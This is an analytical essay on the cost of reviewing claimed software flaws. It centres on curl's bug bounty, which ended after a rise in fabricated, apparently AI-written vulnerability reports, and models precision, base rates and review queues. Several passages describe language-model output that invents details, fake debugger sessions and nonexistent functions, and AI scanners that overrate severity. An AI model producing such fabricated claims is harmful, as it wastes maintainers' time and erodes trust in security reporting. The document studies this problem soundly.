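# The cost of judging claimed flaws when reviewers receive too many

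## How a claimed flaw is judged

People who write software, scientific papers or proofs rely on others to point out their mistakes. Someone then has to decide whether each claimed mistake is real and whether anyone should act on it, which takes time and skill. With a language model, anyone can now raise a technical objection with very little of either, and some reviewers receive more objections than they can check. An early case reached the software project curl at the end of 2023.

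curl is a free program, with a library called libcurl, that transfers data over the internet. Phones, cars, televisions and game consoles contain it. On the morning of 28 December 2023 a user with the handle hackers_ sent the project a security report entitled *Buffer Overflow Vulnerability in WebSocket Handling*, which became public on 2 January 2024. A buffer overflow occurs when a program writes more data into a stretch of memory than fits there, and an attacker can sometimes exploit the surplus to run code of their own. hackers_ pointed to a line in curl's code for WebSocket, a protocol for two-way connections, where the program copies text with `strcpy`, a function that does not check lengths. The report included a proposed fix. Its instructions for reproducing the fault were thin: trigger the WebSocket code "with a crafted request", supply a value longer than the buffer, and observe.

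In *The I in LLM stands for intelligence*, Daniel Stenberg, who founded curl and leads its development, describes a report that claimed an overflow in curl's code. He thought it looked better than the average first submission. It was tidy and in proper English, and its sender had a decent reputation on HackerOne, the platform where curl received such reports. Nineteen minutes after acknowledging the report, Stenberg had read the code three times without finding the overflow, and he asked where exactly it was. He asked several more questions but got only invented details in reply. That afternoon he closed the report as "not applicable" because no overflow existed. He suspected that a large language model had written the replies but could not be certain.

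Here, a *claim* is a statement that a specific piece of work contains a specific flaw. The *critic* is the person or AI system that makes the claim, and the *adjudicator* decides whether it is valid and whether it matters. An invalid claim is a *false alarm*. The *adjudication cost* is the time, money and attention spent reaching a verdict. It excludes repairs. Stenberg's 2026 post *The pressure* lists several repair tasks that accompany a security report, including writing the patch, working out when the bug entered the code and drafting a public advisory.

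Reviewers judge claimed flaws in several settings. A bug bounty is a standing offer of money to outsiders who find security flaws; curl ran one from April 2019 to January 2026. In peer review, researchers read a colleague's manuscript and list objections, the authors often answer in a *rebuttal*, and an editor or committee decides. AI critics are models that look for faults in code, papers or the output of other models. Some are used for *scalable oversight*, the attempt to help people supervise AI work they could not check well unaided.

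A critic's *precision* is the share of its claims that are valid, and its *recall* is the share of existing flaws that it reports. A critic that reports every suspicion tends to gain recall and lose precision, which leaves the adjudicator with more invalid claims to judge. This effect is stronger when the *base rate*, the share of inspected items that are flawed, is low.

### The steps of a verdict

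curl's security team had seven members when Stenberg described its procedure in *From suspicion to published curl CVE*. Someone answered a new report within the hour, on average. The team dismissed most reports quickly, but an assessment could take anything from hours to several days and usually occupied several people.

The adjudicator must first work out what the critic is claiming. In his June 2026 guide, *Do excellent vulnerability reports*, Stenberg complains that reporters now send very long texts that explain the same thing three times. He asks them to open with a human-written paragraph that states the problem and the harm in a few sentences, which they cannot do until they understand the flaw.

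The reviewer next checks the place in the code where the flaw is claimed to be. The link hackers_ had supplied to the exact line should have made this step short, but whether a copy overflows depends on what the program does before it copies. A reader commenting under Stenberg's post pointed out that nobody had followed the logic through the tests that surround the `strcpy` call.

The adjudicator then tries to trigger the fault. A good report contains a *reproducer*, a script or program that does this. If the reporter leaves it out, the receiving team has to write one, which it also needs for testing the eventual fix. A reproducer can itself be wrong. *Copilot or Culprit?* (Liu, Lyu and colleagues, 2026) examined 120,918 bug reports from 101 open-source projects. Two language models labelled the reports, and three human reviewers settled the models' disagreements. Project maintainers rejected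 23.5% of the openly AI-generated reproducers, compared with 5.1% of the others, though the higher figure represents only eight of 34 scripts.

Liu and colleagues also counted what maintainers did in the 30 days after a report arrived. Maintainers took two actions on average for a report with no known AI involvement. Half of these actions were validation, where maintainers investigated code more than twice as often as they ran tests. Requests for information and checks for duplicates made up about a fifth of all actions. The counts suggest where maintainers spend their effort, though they don't measure hours.

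A program may do exactly what the critic describes and still be working as intended, so the adjudicator also has to check the documentation. In May 2026 curl received a scan of its 178,000 lines of code by Mythos, an AI model from Anthropic. The scan listed five "confirmed" vulnerabilities. In *Mythos finds a curl vulnerability* (2026), Stenberg reports that the security team spent several hours investigating them and accepted one, of low severity. Three of the others were shortcomings already stated in curl's documentation, and the fourth was an ordinary bug. Mythos had apparently read the code correctly in these cases but misjudged what curl guarantees its users.

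A reported flaw can be a real bug without being a vulnerability, so a security team must also judge which kind it is. The *Vulnerability Disclosure Policy* for curl lists many problems that it doesn't count as vulnerabilities, including small memory leaks, faults in experimental features, and most crashes that a malicious server can cause. It also excludes attacks that require tricking someone into typing a harmful command, because an attacker who can do that can do worse without curl. Many of these exclusions depend on a view about who is responsible for what.

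If the flaw is of the right kind, the team rates it Low, Medium, High or Critical. It considers how hard the attack is, which settings and privileges it needs and what damage it does, and it refuses to use the industry's common numerical score. Critics often get the rating wrong even when they have found a real flaw. Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) reports on 1,752 findings in open-source software that the model Mythos had rated high or critical. Independent security firms, and in a few cases Anthropic's own staff, checked them and found that 90.6% were real but only 62.4% deserved one of the two top ratings, so nearly a third of the real flaws were less serious than Mythos had estimated.

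The team must also compare the report with earlier ones. Stenberg warns reporters that their report may duplicate one the project has already seen seven times. Rejected claims can also come back. In October 2025, *Buffer Overflow in WebSocket Handshake* (aybanda, 2025) again reported an overflow through `strcpy` in the same source file.

curl then answers the reporter, explaining any rejection, and publishes every report, valid or not, once it has dealt with it. Stenberg writes in *Scrutinize our assessments* (2026) that the team can reassess a report if someone makes a convincing argument against the published assessment. A reporter can also appeal outside the project. curl assigns numbers to its own vulnerabilities in CVE, a public catalogue, but the organisation MITRE can overrule it. In *a CVE dispute* Stenberg describes such an appeal over a bug in how curl compared certain odd host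 names with a website's certificate. curl had fixed the bug in December 2025, so the dispute was only about whether it should get a number. curl had declined to assign one because an attack needed a chain of very unlikely conditions. MITRE asked for the reasons in February, May and June 2026, and Stenberg sent virtually the same answer each time. MITRE sided with curl on 24 June.

Giving in would have saved curl that trouble but made work for others. Stenberg estimates that libcurl has about thirty billion installations, and each new CVE number prompts security teams around the world to work on updates. An adjudicator who accepts too many claims burdens those teams, but rejecting too many leaves users exposed.

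Software can do several of these steps because the evidence they need is already on file. It can find the line of code, trace which functions call it, run a reproducer against several versions and search for similar old reports. Maintainers already use AI this way. Liu and colleagues found that, of the maintainer actions that involved AI, 40% were code investigation, 28% were proposing fixes, and 16% were reproduction and testing. AI was involved in only 0.65% of requests for information, a smaller share than for most other kinds of action. The missing information is usually something only the reporter knows.

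Whether behaviour is intended, and whether a harm is worth acting on, depends on what the software is for. A project can write down some of these judgements in advance. In *Not a Security Issue* (May 2026), Andrew Nesbitt described running two AI-assisted scanners on curl. The scanners applied the project's disclosure policy and labelled a whole class of findings as real bugs but not security issues. curl's maintainers had already made those judgements. Cases that the written rules do not cover still need someone who knows how people use the program.

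### True, a flaw, and important

The adjudicator therefore has to decide whether the statement is true, whether it describes a flaw, and whether the flaw matters. Whether the statement is true depends on the code. Calling something a flaw requires a standard, such as a specification, the documentation or the designer's intention. A flaw's importance depends on its consequences for users. The WebSocket report was false. Mythos flagged a real behaviour, but it was documented and broke no promise. *Over-reporting* means making claims that are false, trivial or rated too severe, to an extent that burdens the adjudicator, so it can involve an error on any of the three questions.

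A report can identify a real bug but describe it incorrectly or propose a fix that maintainers reject. Liu and colleagues found that, in reports maintainers accepted as valid, maintainers still rejected about a third of the technical explanations and a third of the proposed fixes.

In a 2022 dispute at curl, people agreed on the facts of a claimed flaw but disagreed about how to judge it. On 24 March a reporter described a fault in curl's handling of MQTT, a messaging protocol. If a server closed the connection in the middle of a message, libcurl kept treating the connection as open and ready to read. It read nothing and tried again, over and over, at full processor speed. A timeout, a minimum-speed setting or the application's own progress function could end the loop, but none of them was active by default.

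The reporter considered this a denial-of-service vulnerability because a malicious server could tie up a program with almost no effort. Stenberg saw the point and compared the harm with what applications already had to cope with. Any server can stall a transfer forever by sending nothing more. A time limit that guards against this also stops the loop, so the fault seriously affected only applications that already allowed endless transfers. The loop is arguably worse than a stall because it keeps a processor busy. Stenberg replied that a transfer over a very fast network can do the same, though he conceded that this ends when the transfer finishes. He thought it irrelevant how little effort the attack took. In *This busy-loop is not a security issue* he calls the case difficult and the bug "terribly annoying", but concludes that it was not a vulnerability. The reporter disagreed, and curl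 fixed the fault as an ordinary bug.

curl's present policy excludes busy loops that eventually end and, under another entry, transfers that never do. The boundary is still fine. In June 2025 the project accepted an endless loop in its WebSocket code as a vulnerability of low severity. According to curl's *WebSocket endless loop* (2025), an application caught in that loop could escape only by killing the thread or process, whereas the MQTT loop had left it several ways out.

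The same separation applies to a scientific paper. A reviewer who objects that an experiment had only forty participants may be right about the number but wrong that the design needed more. Even if the design did need more, other evidence may still support the main conclusion.

### Why bounty programmes reject reports

In *From Reviewers' Lens*, Zheng, Zhou and colleagues (2025) collected 9,942 public HackerOne reports, of which the receiving organisations had accepted 8,542 and rejected 1,400. To learn why reports were rejected, they annotated reports by hand in only the most frequent category, information disclosure (931 reports), in which a system reveals something it should keep private.

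Their list has fifteen entries, and few of them cover false claims. One groups false positives with known bugs and faults that nobody could reproduce. Another covers reports that show no reproducible issue or security consequence. Most of the rest cover accurate reports that require no action. For example, a server may reveal a version number that is already public, or a file that appears to hold passwords may hold test data. The fault may also be in another company's service, or the affected site may be outside the programme. Some findings are valid but too minor. Duplicates and spam have their own entries.

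Zheng and colleagues do not give the frequency of each reason, but Liu and colleagues do for general bug reports. Among rejected reports with AI involvement, maintainers judged the behaviour to be expected in 25% and the issue to be out of scope in 23%, though a report could have several reasons. Incorrect claims were 4.6 percentage points more common in these reports than in other rejected reports, and 14.4 points more common where AI had discovered the supposed bug itself.

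The HackerOne sample also probably doesn't represent the reports adjudicators receive. Rejected reports make up 14% of the sample, whereas curl rejected more than 85% of the security reports it received in the two years before the MQTT dispute. Curl may attract worse reports than most, but it seems likelier that many organisations seldom publish the reports they reject.

The text of a report rarely shows why a team would reject it. Zheng and colleagues asked GPT-5, an OpenAI model from 2025, to judge whether 1,989 of the reports were valid. It accepted 91% of the valid ones but recognised only 28% of the invalid ones. For information disclosure, the share of invalid reports it caught rose from 29% to 86% when they supplied similar past reports and the reasons any had been rejected. Supplying only the list of assets that each programme covers raised that share to 33% and made the model reject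 more valid reports.

They also suspect that adjudicators favour known names. In 259 pairs of nearly identical reports with different outcomes, the reporter with the higher reputation had the better outcome in 60% and the worse one in 25%. This is weak evidence of favouritism, because HackerOne calculates reputation from past verdicts, so a good outcome raises the score that is supposed to explain it. Reports with similar text can also describe different cases. In one pair, two reporters with very different reputations demonstrated the same trick for making visitors click on something they cannot see, but on pages with very different purposes. Palo Alto Software fixed the fault, while the software project Kubernetes marked its report as informative because a click on its page could not change anything sensitive.

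### Making a claim and refuting it

hackers_ needed only a line number and a familiar warning about `strcpy` to claim an overflow. Running a working reproducer once would have confirmed the claim. Refuting it meant ruling out every route by which too much data could reach that line, because a single such route would make the claim true. A failed test would not have refuted it, because the tester might have used the wrong version or settings. So when Stenberg found nothing, he looked again, and then a third time.

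Some false claims are easy to reject. In the autumn of 2023, the day before curl was due to publish a serious vulnerability, a user reported that the relevant code changes had already leaked. The report mixed up details of older flaws, and the user said that Google's chatbot Bard had found the problem. The team closed it without much research. Stenberg compares such reports to the most stupid spam. Plausible reports take longer to reject because they have no visible defect that would justify stopping early. As Stenberg puts it, "The better the crap, the longer time". Security work also takes precedence over nearly everything else in the project, so false reports take time away from other bug fixes and new features.

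A polished report used to suggest that its writer had done some work. AI has weakened that signal but not removed it. Liu and colleagues found that reports rated high for completeness still had 1.6 times the odds of being judged valid as those rated medium. Using AI to write the report made no measurable difference to validity. Reports for which AI was used to reproduce and test the fault had more than twice the odds of being judged valid.

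The imbalance applies to claims that nobody checked before sending. Stenberg acknowledges that many reporters spend a long time finding and reproducing a fault, and their claims may well take more work to prepare than to judge. His evidence is one maintainer's experience, and the nineteen minutes cover only the time before his first question.

Reviewers can also leave a claimed flaw unjudged. In Liu and colleagues' data, maintainers took fewer than half as many actions on reports of AI-discovered bugs as on reports without known AI involvement. Within 90 days, 160 of the reports of AI-discovered bugs had closed, 96 of them without a clear verdict. Of those 96, 71 had received no comments, and nobody knows how many of the 96 described real bugs.

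## What a stream of claims costs to judge

Stenberg's first look at the WebSocket report took nineteen minutes of one person's time. In *Death by a thousand slops* (2025), he estimated that three or four members of curl's security team look at each report, perhaps for 30 minutes each and sometimes for as long as three hours. Taking the midpoint of 3.5 people, half an hour each comes to 1.75 person-hours per report.

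### Cost per valid flaw

Let *c* be the person-hours needed for one verdict and *p* the fraction of claims that are valid. An adjudicator has to judge 1/*p* claims, on average, to find a valid one, so each valid flaw takes *c*/*p* person-hours. Before AI-written reports became common, curl confirmed roughly 15% of its reports as vulnerabilities, so each confirmed vulnerability took about 12 person-hours. In the first half of 2025 it confirmed about 5%, which raises the figure to 35 person-hours if the effort per report is the same. If everyone involved needs three hours, a verdict takes 10.5 person-hours, and a confirmed vulnerability takes 70 person-hours at the 15% rate and 210 at the 5% rate.

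Stenberg works on curl full time, but he wrote that his colleagues might have only three hours a week for it. At the average of two reports a week, judging them takes the team 3.5 person-hours a week by the lower estimate. Eight poor reports arrived in the week before he wrote, and judging that many takes 14 person-hours by the lower estimate and 84 by the upper one.

The confirmed rate leaves out reports that expose ordinary bugs, which curl also fixes. If 5% of reports were confirmed and another 20% exposed ordinary bugs, the team would spend seven hours per useful report instead of 35. How much this difference matters depends on how much the project values fixing an ordinary bug.

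A much larger share of reports was valid on the bounty platforms a decade ago. *Banishing Misaligned Incentives for Validating Reports in Bug-Bounty Platforms* (Laszka, Zhao and Grossklags, 2016) cites figures of 34.5% invalid reports for the public programmes on Bugcrowd and 54% for HackerOne before it took measures against poor reports. At those rates an organisation judged between 1.5 and 2.2 reports for each valid one, while curl judged twenty because only 5% of its reports were valid. The older figures are averages over many programmes, though, and some of those programmes may have had as low a share of valid reports as curl.

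Pesoli, Errico and Cavallaro (2026), in *Demystifying the Mythos or Disrupting Bugonomics?*, use the same ratio in dollars and add the cost of generating the claims. They apply it to a search of the Firefox browser by Claude Opus 4.6, an Anthropic model, which led to 112 reports. Mozilla, which develops Firefox, accepted 22 of them as vulnerabilities, or one in 5.1. If an expert takes between half an hour and two hours to check a report, at $100 to $250 an hour, each accepted vulnerability costs $255 to $2,545 to validate. The range is so wide because the hours and wages are assumptions. Pesoli and colleagues want anyone who announces AI-discovered vulnerabilities to publish the number of reports submitted and the hours reviewers spent on them. Without the number of reports, readers can't estimate *p* from a count of confirmed vulnerabilities.

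### Precision and the base rate

Precision depends on the work under inspection as well as on the critic. Let π be the base rate and *h* the critic's recall, also called its hit rate. Let *f* be the false-alarm rate, the share of sound items that it flags. Valid claims then make up πh of all inspected items and false alarms make up (1−π)f, so

p = πh / (πh + (1−π)f).

Suppose a critic with *h* = 0.9 and *f* = 0.1 inspects 1,000 functions in a program, of which 50 are flawed. It flags 45 of the flawed functions and 95 of the 950 sound ones, for a precision of 32%. The developers then fix most of the flaws, and the critic inspects a later version in which only ten of the 1,000 functions are flawed. It flags nine flawed functions and 99 sound ones, so its precision falls to 8% even though the critic hasn't changed. The number of claims has fallen only from 140 to 108, while the number of verdicts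 needed per valid flaw has risen from about three to twelve. As a project improves its code and keeps running the same critic on it, reviewers must judge more claims to find each remaining flaw.

Security researchers met this problem long before language models, in systems that watch computers for signs of intrusion. Axelsson, in *The Base-Rate Fallacy and the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection* (2000), imagined a small site that logs a million records a day. Two intrusions a day leave traces in about ten records each, so the base rate is about 2 in 100,000. Even a detector that catches every intrusion needs a false-alarm rate of about 1 in 100,000 for two thirds of its alarms to be right. At the same false-alarm rate, a detector that catches only 70% of intrusions is still right in 58% of its alarms. But at a false-alarm rate of 1 in 1,000, only about 2% of alarms are right, even if the detector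 catches every intrusion.

The critic in the example behaves the same way. At a base rate of 1%, perfect recall would raise its precision from 8% to 9%, while cutting its false-alarm rate from 10% to 1% would raise precision to 48%. When flaws are rare, a developer who wants to reduce the adjudicator's workload should work on false alarms first.

*HALLMARK* (Kim, Brendel and Reizinger, 2026) tested AI citation checkers, which look for references that a language model has made up, on a collection in which slightly more than half the references were false or contained deliberate errors. GPT-5.1, an OpenAI model from 2025, flagged 84% of the bad references and 41% of the good ones, and about 71% of its flags were correct. If only 2% of references were bad, which is closer to what a conference might face, the same rates would mean that only 4% of its flags were correct. Gemini 2.5 Flash, a Google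 model, caught just half of the bad references but flagged only 10% of the good ones, so 9% of its flags would be correct under the same conditions. An author with fifty genuine references could expect GPT-5.1 to flag about twenty of them and Gemini about five.

Kim and colleagues also let GPT-5.1 look references up in databases. It then caught 97% of the bad ones, but its false-alarm rate rose to 48% because it tended to flag a reference as soon as one search found nothing. If 2% of references were bad, precision would stay at 4%. A user would find more bad references but would have to check about as many flagged references to find each one.

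### When the adjudicator also errs

So far we have assumed that every verdict is correct. An adjudicator who accepts 90% of valid claims and 10% of invalid ones can still pass on mostly false findings when nearly all incoming claims are false. Out of 1,000 claims with a precision of 5%, this adjudicator accepts 45 of the 50 valid claims and 95 of the 950 invalid ones, so 68% of the accepted claims are false. At a precision of 15%, the false share is 39%. This is the same calculation as for the critic, with incoming claims in place of the program's functions.

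If a second adjudicator with the same error rates independently re-examined the 140 accepted claims, about 41 valid claims and ten false ones would remain. This would raise the valid share to 81% with a modest number of extra verdicts, but it would also reject a few more real flaws. The gain is probably smaller in practice, because adjudicators who read the same misleading report may well make the same mistake.

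The adjudicator's errors also distort the confirmed rate. In the example, the adjudicator accepts 14% of claims, though only 5% are valid. An adjudicator who accepts 10% of invalid claims and most valid ones will confirm at least 10% of all claims, however few are valid. curl's team confirms about 5% of reports, so it wrongly accepts at most about one invalid report in twenty. The example's 10% rate of wrong acceptances is too high for curl, but it may suit reviewers who know the work less well.

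An AI adjudicator can do much worse. Zheng and colleagues measured GPT-5's error rates when it had only the reports to judge from. At those rates, if 5% of claims were true, GPT-5 would accept nearly three quarters of all claims, and 94% of those it accepted would be false.

Researchers who measure a critic's precision with an AI judge run the same risk. *LLM-based Vulnerability Detection at Project Scale* (2026) used Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, to check 6,442 warnings from vulnerability detectors against the code of real projects. The detectors that used language models had high rates of false warnings, and most warnings from the traditional detectors were also false. If Codex tended to accept well-argued warnings, the actual rates of false warnings were higher than reported.

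### Which claims are worth judging

Let *B* be the benefit of catching a flaw, in the same units as *c*. Judging a claim is worthwhile if *pB* exceeds *c*, or equivalently if *B* exceeds *c*/*p*. Using the lower estimate of curl's effort, and assuming 5% of reports are confirmed, judging a report is worthwhile if catching a confirmed vulnerability is worth more than 35 person-hours.

An organisation that pays bounties has to subtract them from the benefit of the reports. In the model of Laszka and colleagues, each valid report brings the organisation a value *V* minus the bounty *b*, and every report costs *c* to process. If a share *p* of reports is valid, the programme is worth running when *p*(*V* − *b*) exceeds *c*. By July 2025 curl had paid just over $90,000 for 81 vulnerabilities, about $1,100 each. At $100 an hour, the low end of the range that Pesoli and colleagues use, the judging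 needed to find one valid report would cost about as much as the bounty if 15% of reports were confirmed, and about three times as much if 5% were.

Because so many devices contain libcurl, finding a serious vulnerability is surely worth far more than 35 hours of anyone's time. Under the rule, it may therefore make sense for curl to keep judging reports even when nineteen in twenty are wrong. But the hours come from a few people, several of whom have little time for curl, while everyone who uses the software benefits, so judging a claim can be worthwhile for the world but not for the person who has to do it.

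When the adjudicator can err, wrongly accepting a claim has a cost as well. Let *a* be the share of valid claims that the adjudicator accepts, *e* the share of invalid claims accepted, and *L* the loss from acting on a false one, such as the work of patching sound code. The rule becomes

apB − e(1−p)L > c.

Suppose a flaw is worth 100 hours, a verdict takes 1.75 hours and 5% of claims are correct. Before subtracting the time for the verdict, a perfect adjudicator gains an average of five hours per claim. An adjudicator who accepts 90% of correct claims and 10% of wrong ones, and loses 20 hours for each wrong claim accepted, gains 2.6 hours, which is still more than the verdict takes. If the loss is 40 hours, the gain falls to 0.7 hours and the claim is not worth judging.

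The rule works best on single claims or on kinds of claim that the adjudicator can tell apart. A stream with an average precision of 5% may contain reports with a working reproducer, many of them valid, and reports without one, nearly all of them false. Applying the rule to the average could lead the adjudicator to judge everything or nothing, when it would be better to judge only the reports with a reproducer. Adjudicators who cannot judge every claim worth judging should start with those that have the highest *pB*/*c*, the expected benefit per hour of work.

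An organisation can also discourage reports by making them more laborious to submit. Oyama, Kamba and Ota (2026), in *Bug Bounty Programs in the AI Era*, modelled a company whose bounty platform does this. Fewer researchers take part, so the company has fewer reports to judge, but attackers get to more of the flaws first. If the bounty stays the same, the extra hurdle benefits the company only when the cost of judging reports is high enough, and this threshold is higher for companies with more to lose from a breach. The threshold also depends on parameter values chosen for illustration. The model leaves out worthless reports, although deterring them is the main purpose of such hurdles.

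### The queue

The cost per claim does not measure how long a claim waits. Suppose adjudicators can judge μ claims a week and an average of λ claims arrive each week, at random moments. In the simplest textbook queue, where most verdicts are quick and a few take much longer, the mean time from a claim's arrival to its verdict is 1/(μ−λ) weeks. If adjudicators can judge ten claims a week and an average of eight arrive, the mean time is half a week. If 9.5 arrive, it is two weeks, so a rise of less than a fifth in arrivals quadruples the time to a verdict. If ten or more arrive, the mean time grows without limit.

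Even when adjudicators can judge more claims than arrive on average, some claims wait, because they arrive unevenly and adjudicators cannot save unused hours from a quiet week for a busy one. As average arrivals approach capacity, adjudicators have fewer quiet weeks to catch up.

Bartolucci and Vivo (2026), in *Queue & AI*, use a more general formula for work that waits for human attention. Let ρ = λ/μ be the share of capacity in use. Let *v* measure how much verdict times vary: it is their variance divided by the square of their mean. The mean time to a verdict is then

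1/μ + [ρ/(1−ρ)] × [(1+v)/2] × 1/μ.

The first term is the time spent judging, and the rest is time spent waiting. The textbook queue has *v* = 1. curl's estimate fits that quite well, since *v* is exactly 1 if nine reports in ten take half an hour per person and the tenth takes three hours. A stream with rarer but much longer investigations has a higher *v*, and every claim queued behind one of those investigations has to wait. The table gives the mean time to a verdict, in weeks, at a capacity of ten claims a week.

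| Claims per week | All verdicts take equally long (*v* = 0) | Textbook queue (*v* = 1) | A few take very long (*v* = 4) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 0.3 | 0.5 | 1.1 |
| 9.5 | 1.05 | 2 | 4.85 |

False claims delay the valid ones behind them. At 9.5 claims a week and a precision of 5%, about nine are false. Removing half of the false ones would cut the mean time to a verdict in the textbook queue from two weeks to a day and a half. Adding capacity for one more verdict a week would instead cut it to five days.

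When claims arrive faster than reviewers can judge them, the backlog grows by the difference. If twelve claims arrive each week and reviewers can judge ten, about a hundred will be unjudged after a year. *Flow-by-Flow* (2026), which proposes rules for institutions that review AI output, measures work in hours of review and states that the backlog has no upper bound if the work admitted exceeds capacity on average. An institution can keep its reviewers' hours within capacity by limiting what it admits. But if submissions keep growing at a steady rate and capacity doesn't, the share admitted has to shrink towards zero. If submissions doubled every year, the institution would have to halve that share every year.

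### Where the model fails

Treating *c* as a constant is the weakest assumption, because better reports take longer to judge, a point Stenberg makes again in *High volume AI vulnerability reports* (2026), his slides for a talk in October. Oyama and colleagues concede that their own model has the same weakness, since dismissing an obviously worthless report is cheaper than verifying a real finding. The cost per valid flaw can allow for this. If a verdict costs *c*₁ for a valid claim and *c*₀ for an invalid one, each valid flaw costs

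c₁ + c₀(1−p)/p.

Suppose curl's maintainers need 10.5 person-hours to confirm a real vulnerability but only half a person-hour to dismiss a false report. Including the time spent on false reports, each confirmed vulnerability then takes 20 person-hours if 5% of reports are confirmed, and a little over 13 if 15% are. Precision matters much less than in the simple version. If the false reports are plausible enough to take three person-hours each, the total at 5% is 67.5 person-hours. Critics that write more convincingly can therefore increase the time reviewers spend without becoming any less precise.

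The model also treats all valid claims as equally useful. A second report of a known flaw may be correct but add no new information, so where duplicates are common, *p* should count only new flaws. Flaws also vary in severity, so a critic that finds many trivial ones can have high precision and still fail the break-even test.

The base-rate formula needs a count of inspected items, which is clear for a list of references but not for a program. The items could be lines, functions or files, and π and *f* depend on which one is counted. They also depend on what counts as a flaw. Kim and colleagues found that citation checkers ranked differently depending on how real papers cited inaccurately, for example under the wrong venue, were treated. Both *h* and *f* also change as a project improves. The remaining flaws are probably harder to find, which would lower *h* and make precision fall even faster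 than in the example.

Incentives also affect precision. In Laszka and colleagues' model, a reporter who earns a bounty for each valid report and loses nothing for an invalid one does best by submitting every report without checking it.

Random arrivals describe curl's reports poorly. At a steady average of two a week, eight or more should arrive in one week only about once in 17 years. Either the average was rising in July 2025 or reports tend to come in bursts, and bursts make the wait longer than the table shows. In the queue model, every claim also stays until someone judges it with the usual care, but overloaded reviewers tend to look less closely or drop claims altogether.

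### The $315 scan

One of the October slides quotes a calculation of the cost of scanning a whole program and reviewing the findings. An AI scan of a business application with 1.8 million lines of code cost $315 in fees and produced 3,560 findings, 1,000 of them rated high-severity. Reviewing the findings at 30 minutes each would cost $128,000. Stenberg credits the figures to Contrast Security, a company that sells security software. Markovic (2026) had already repeated them in the trade press in August, in *AI AppSec tools agree on just 5% of security findings*.

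Contrast Security's *The Hidden Cost of AI Security Scanners* estimates the cost of reviewing 3,560 findings from a scan that used Claude Sonnet 4.6, a mid-sized Anthropic model, with simple instructions. It prices a security engineer at $72 an hour and assumes that each finding takes half an hour to review. Each review would then cost $36, and all of them would take 1,780 hours, most of a working year. Nobody actually spent those hours, and the article also recommends monitoring applications while they run, which is the kind of product the company sells.

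The article also concedes that many of the findings are not worth triaging. One supposedly critical finding concerned a database query that an attacker could allegedly manipulate, but the query contained only a constant written into the program. An engineer could probably reject that in a few minutes. Reviewing only the 1,000 findings rated high-severity would cost $36,000, but the ratings are hard to trust because the scanner rated identical patterns in another application very differently.

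Contrast Security calls the vast majority of the findings noise but doesn't report what share were valid, so its figures don't give a cost per valid flaw. At $36 a verdict, that cost would be $720 if 5% of the findings were valid and $3,600 if 1% were, and the fee would add almost nothing in either case.

A more elaborate scan, with a separate AI agent for each class of vulnerability, produced better findings. The company ran it on only part of the code and estimated that scanning all of it would cost $43,000 to $107,000 in fees, or $65,000 to $150,000 with triage. The total is about the same as for the cheap scan, but most of the money goes to computing, and it is much easier to buy more computing than more time from people who know the code.

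Rerunning a scanner on unchanged code also produces new claims. When the company ran the simple scan three times on the same 50,000-line application, only six of about 35 distinct findings appeared every time, and nearly half appeared just once. A team that scanned every week would keep receiving findings it had never judged, even if the code never changed.

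## False vulnerability reports and the end of curl's bug bounty

curl opened its bug bounty in April 2019 and closed it on 31 January 2026. Its record covers the years before and after language models came into common use. The project's own security team gave the verdicts throughout, which makes the early and late figures easier to compare.

For about the first two years, curl paid the rewards from its sponsors' donations, almost $17,000 in all. A revived fund called the Internet Bug Bounty then took over the payments, but curl's team still decided which reports were valid. When the bounty closed, the technology publication The Stack noticed that curl's HackerOne profile listed $16,300 in payments, while Stenberg gave a total of over $100,000. The profile probably counted only the rewards that curl itself had paid.

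By the start of 2024 the team had received 415 reports. It had confirmed 64 as vulnerabilities and marked 77 as informative, which usually meant an ordinary bug. The other 274, two thirds of the total, described neither. Stenberg nevertheless wrote at the time that rubbish reports had never been a big problem, because the team could usually recognise and discard them quickly.

| Up to | Confirmed vulnerabilities | Rewards paid |
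|---|---|---|
| January 2024 | 64 | over $70,000 |
| July 2025 | 81 | over $90,000 |
| January 2026 | 87 | over $100,000 |

The earlier confirmed rate of roughly 15% varied, and was only 13% for reports received in the two years before March 2022. In *The end of the curl bug-bounty*, his January 2026 announcement, Stenberg dates the decline to the second half of 2024 and says that it accelerated badly in 2025. *Death by a thousand slops* reports that by July 2025 the team had confirmed about 5% of that year's reports, and that about 20% were "AI slop", meaning worthless machine-written material. When Stenberg announced the closure, the confirmed rate since the start of 2025 was below 5%. He gives no figure for 2025 reports that identified ordinary bugs, so the share of useful reports may have fallen less than the confirmed rate.

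The team tried milder measures before it ended the rewards. It added a question to the submission form asking whether the reporter had used AI, which worked for three or four reports before people stopped admitting it. It banned offenders, but they could open a new account the next day. A rejection lowers a reporter's reputation on HackerOne, but that means little to someone who has just joined. Public ridicule discouraged some people but did not end the false reports.

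### What a fabricated report contained

In May 2025 a reporter claimed to have found a new way to attack curl 8.13.0 through HTTP/3, the newest version of the protocol that carries web pages. *Open source security in spite of AI* (Brockmeier, 2026) summarises a talk in which Stenberg described the case at FOSDEM, an open-source conference in Brussels. The report included instructions for setting up a test environment, code for the attack, and a transcript of a session in GDB, a tool for inspecting running or crashed programs. But the supposedly flawed function did not exist in curl, and the GDB session was fake.

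Debugger output normally implies that someone ran the program and saw it fail. A search of the source code would have shown within seconds that the function was missing, but the reporter could have misspelled its name or been looking at another version. A maintainer who assumes good faith will therefore ask. The reporter may then paste the question into a chatbot and send back an apology with more invented details. Stenberg said that he had wasted far too much time on the HTTP/3 report because he was still inexperienced with such fabrications.

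Seth Larson, who works on security at the Python Software Foundation, has a related worry about maintainers who handle reports alone. RedMonk, a software industry analyst firm, quotes him warning that people who do not know how common AI-generated reports are may spend a great deal of time on a false one before they recognise it.

In July 2025 Stenberg published a list of 21 reports that he considered AI slop. Going by their titles, eleven were about supposed memory errors: six buffer overflows, three cases of memory being used or released after it had already been released, and two leaks. One of the overflows was supposedly in a small server that curl uses only for its own tests, so even a real overflow there would hardly have mattered to users. Another title refers to libcurl's supposed use of "a Broken or Risky Cryptographic Algorithm", the name of an entry in a standard catalogue of software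 weaknesses.

*AI Slop and Hallucinations in Vulnerability Assessment* (Ding, Dong and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes fabricated reports written with language models from the false alarms of older scanning tools. Those tools apply fixed, deliberately cautious rules, so they flag harmless code when they lack context. Reviewers can learn which rules to distrust. A language model can compose a new argument for each false claim, so the reviewer has to find the error in each one. The paper also describes reports that present an old flaw as a new discovery. These are especially hard to recognise if the developers fixed the original flaw without announcing it, because no public record contradicts the claim. The paper surveys earlier work and takes its figures on curl from Stenberg, so it does not independently confirm how common fabricated reports are.

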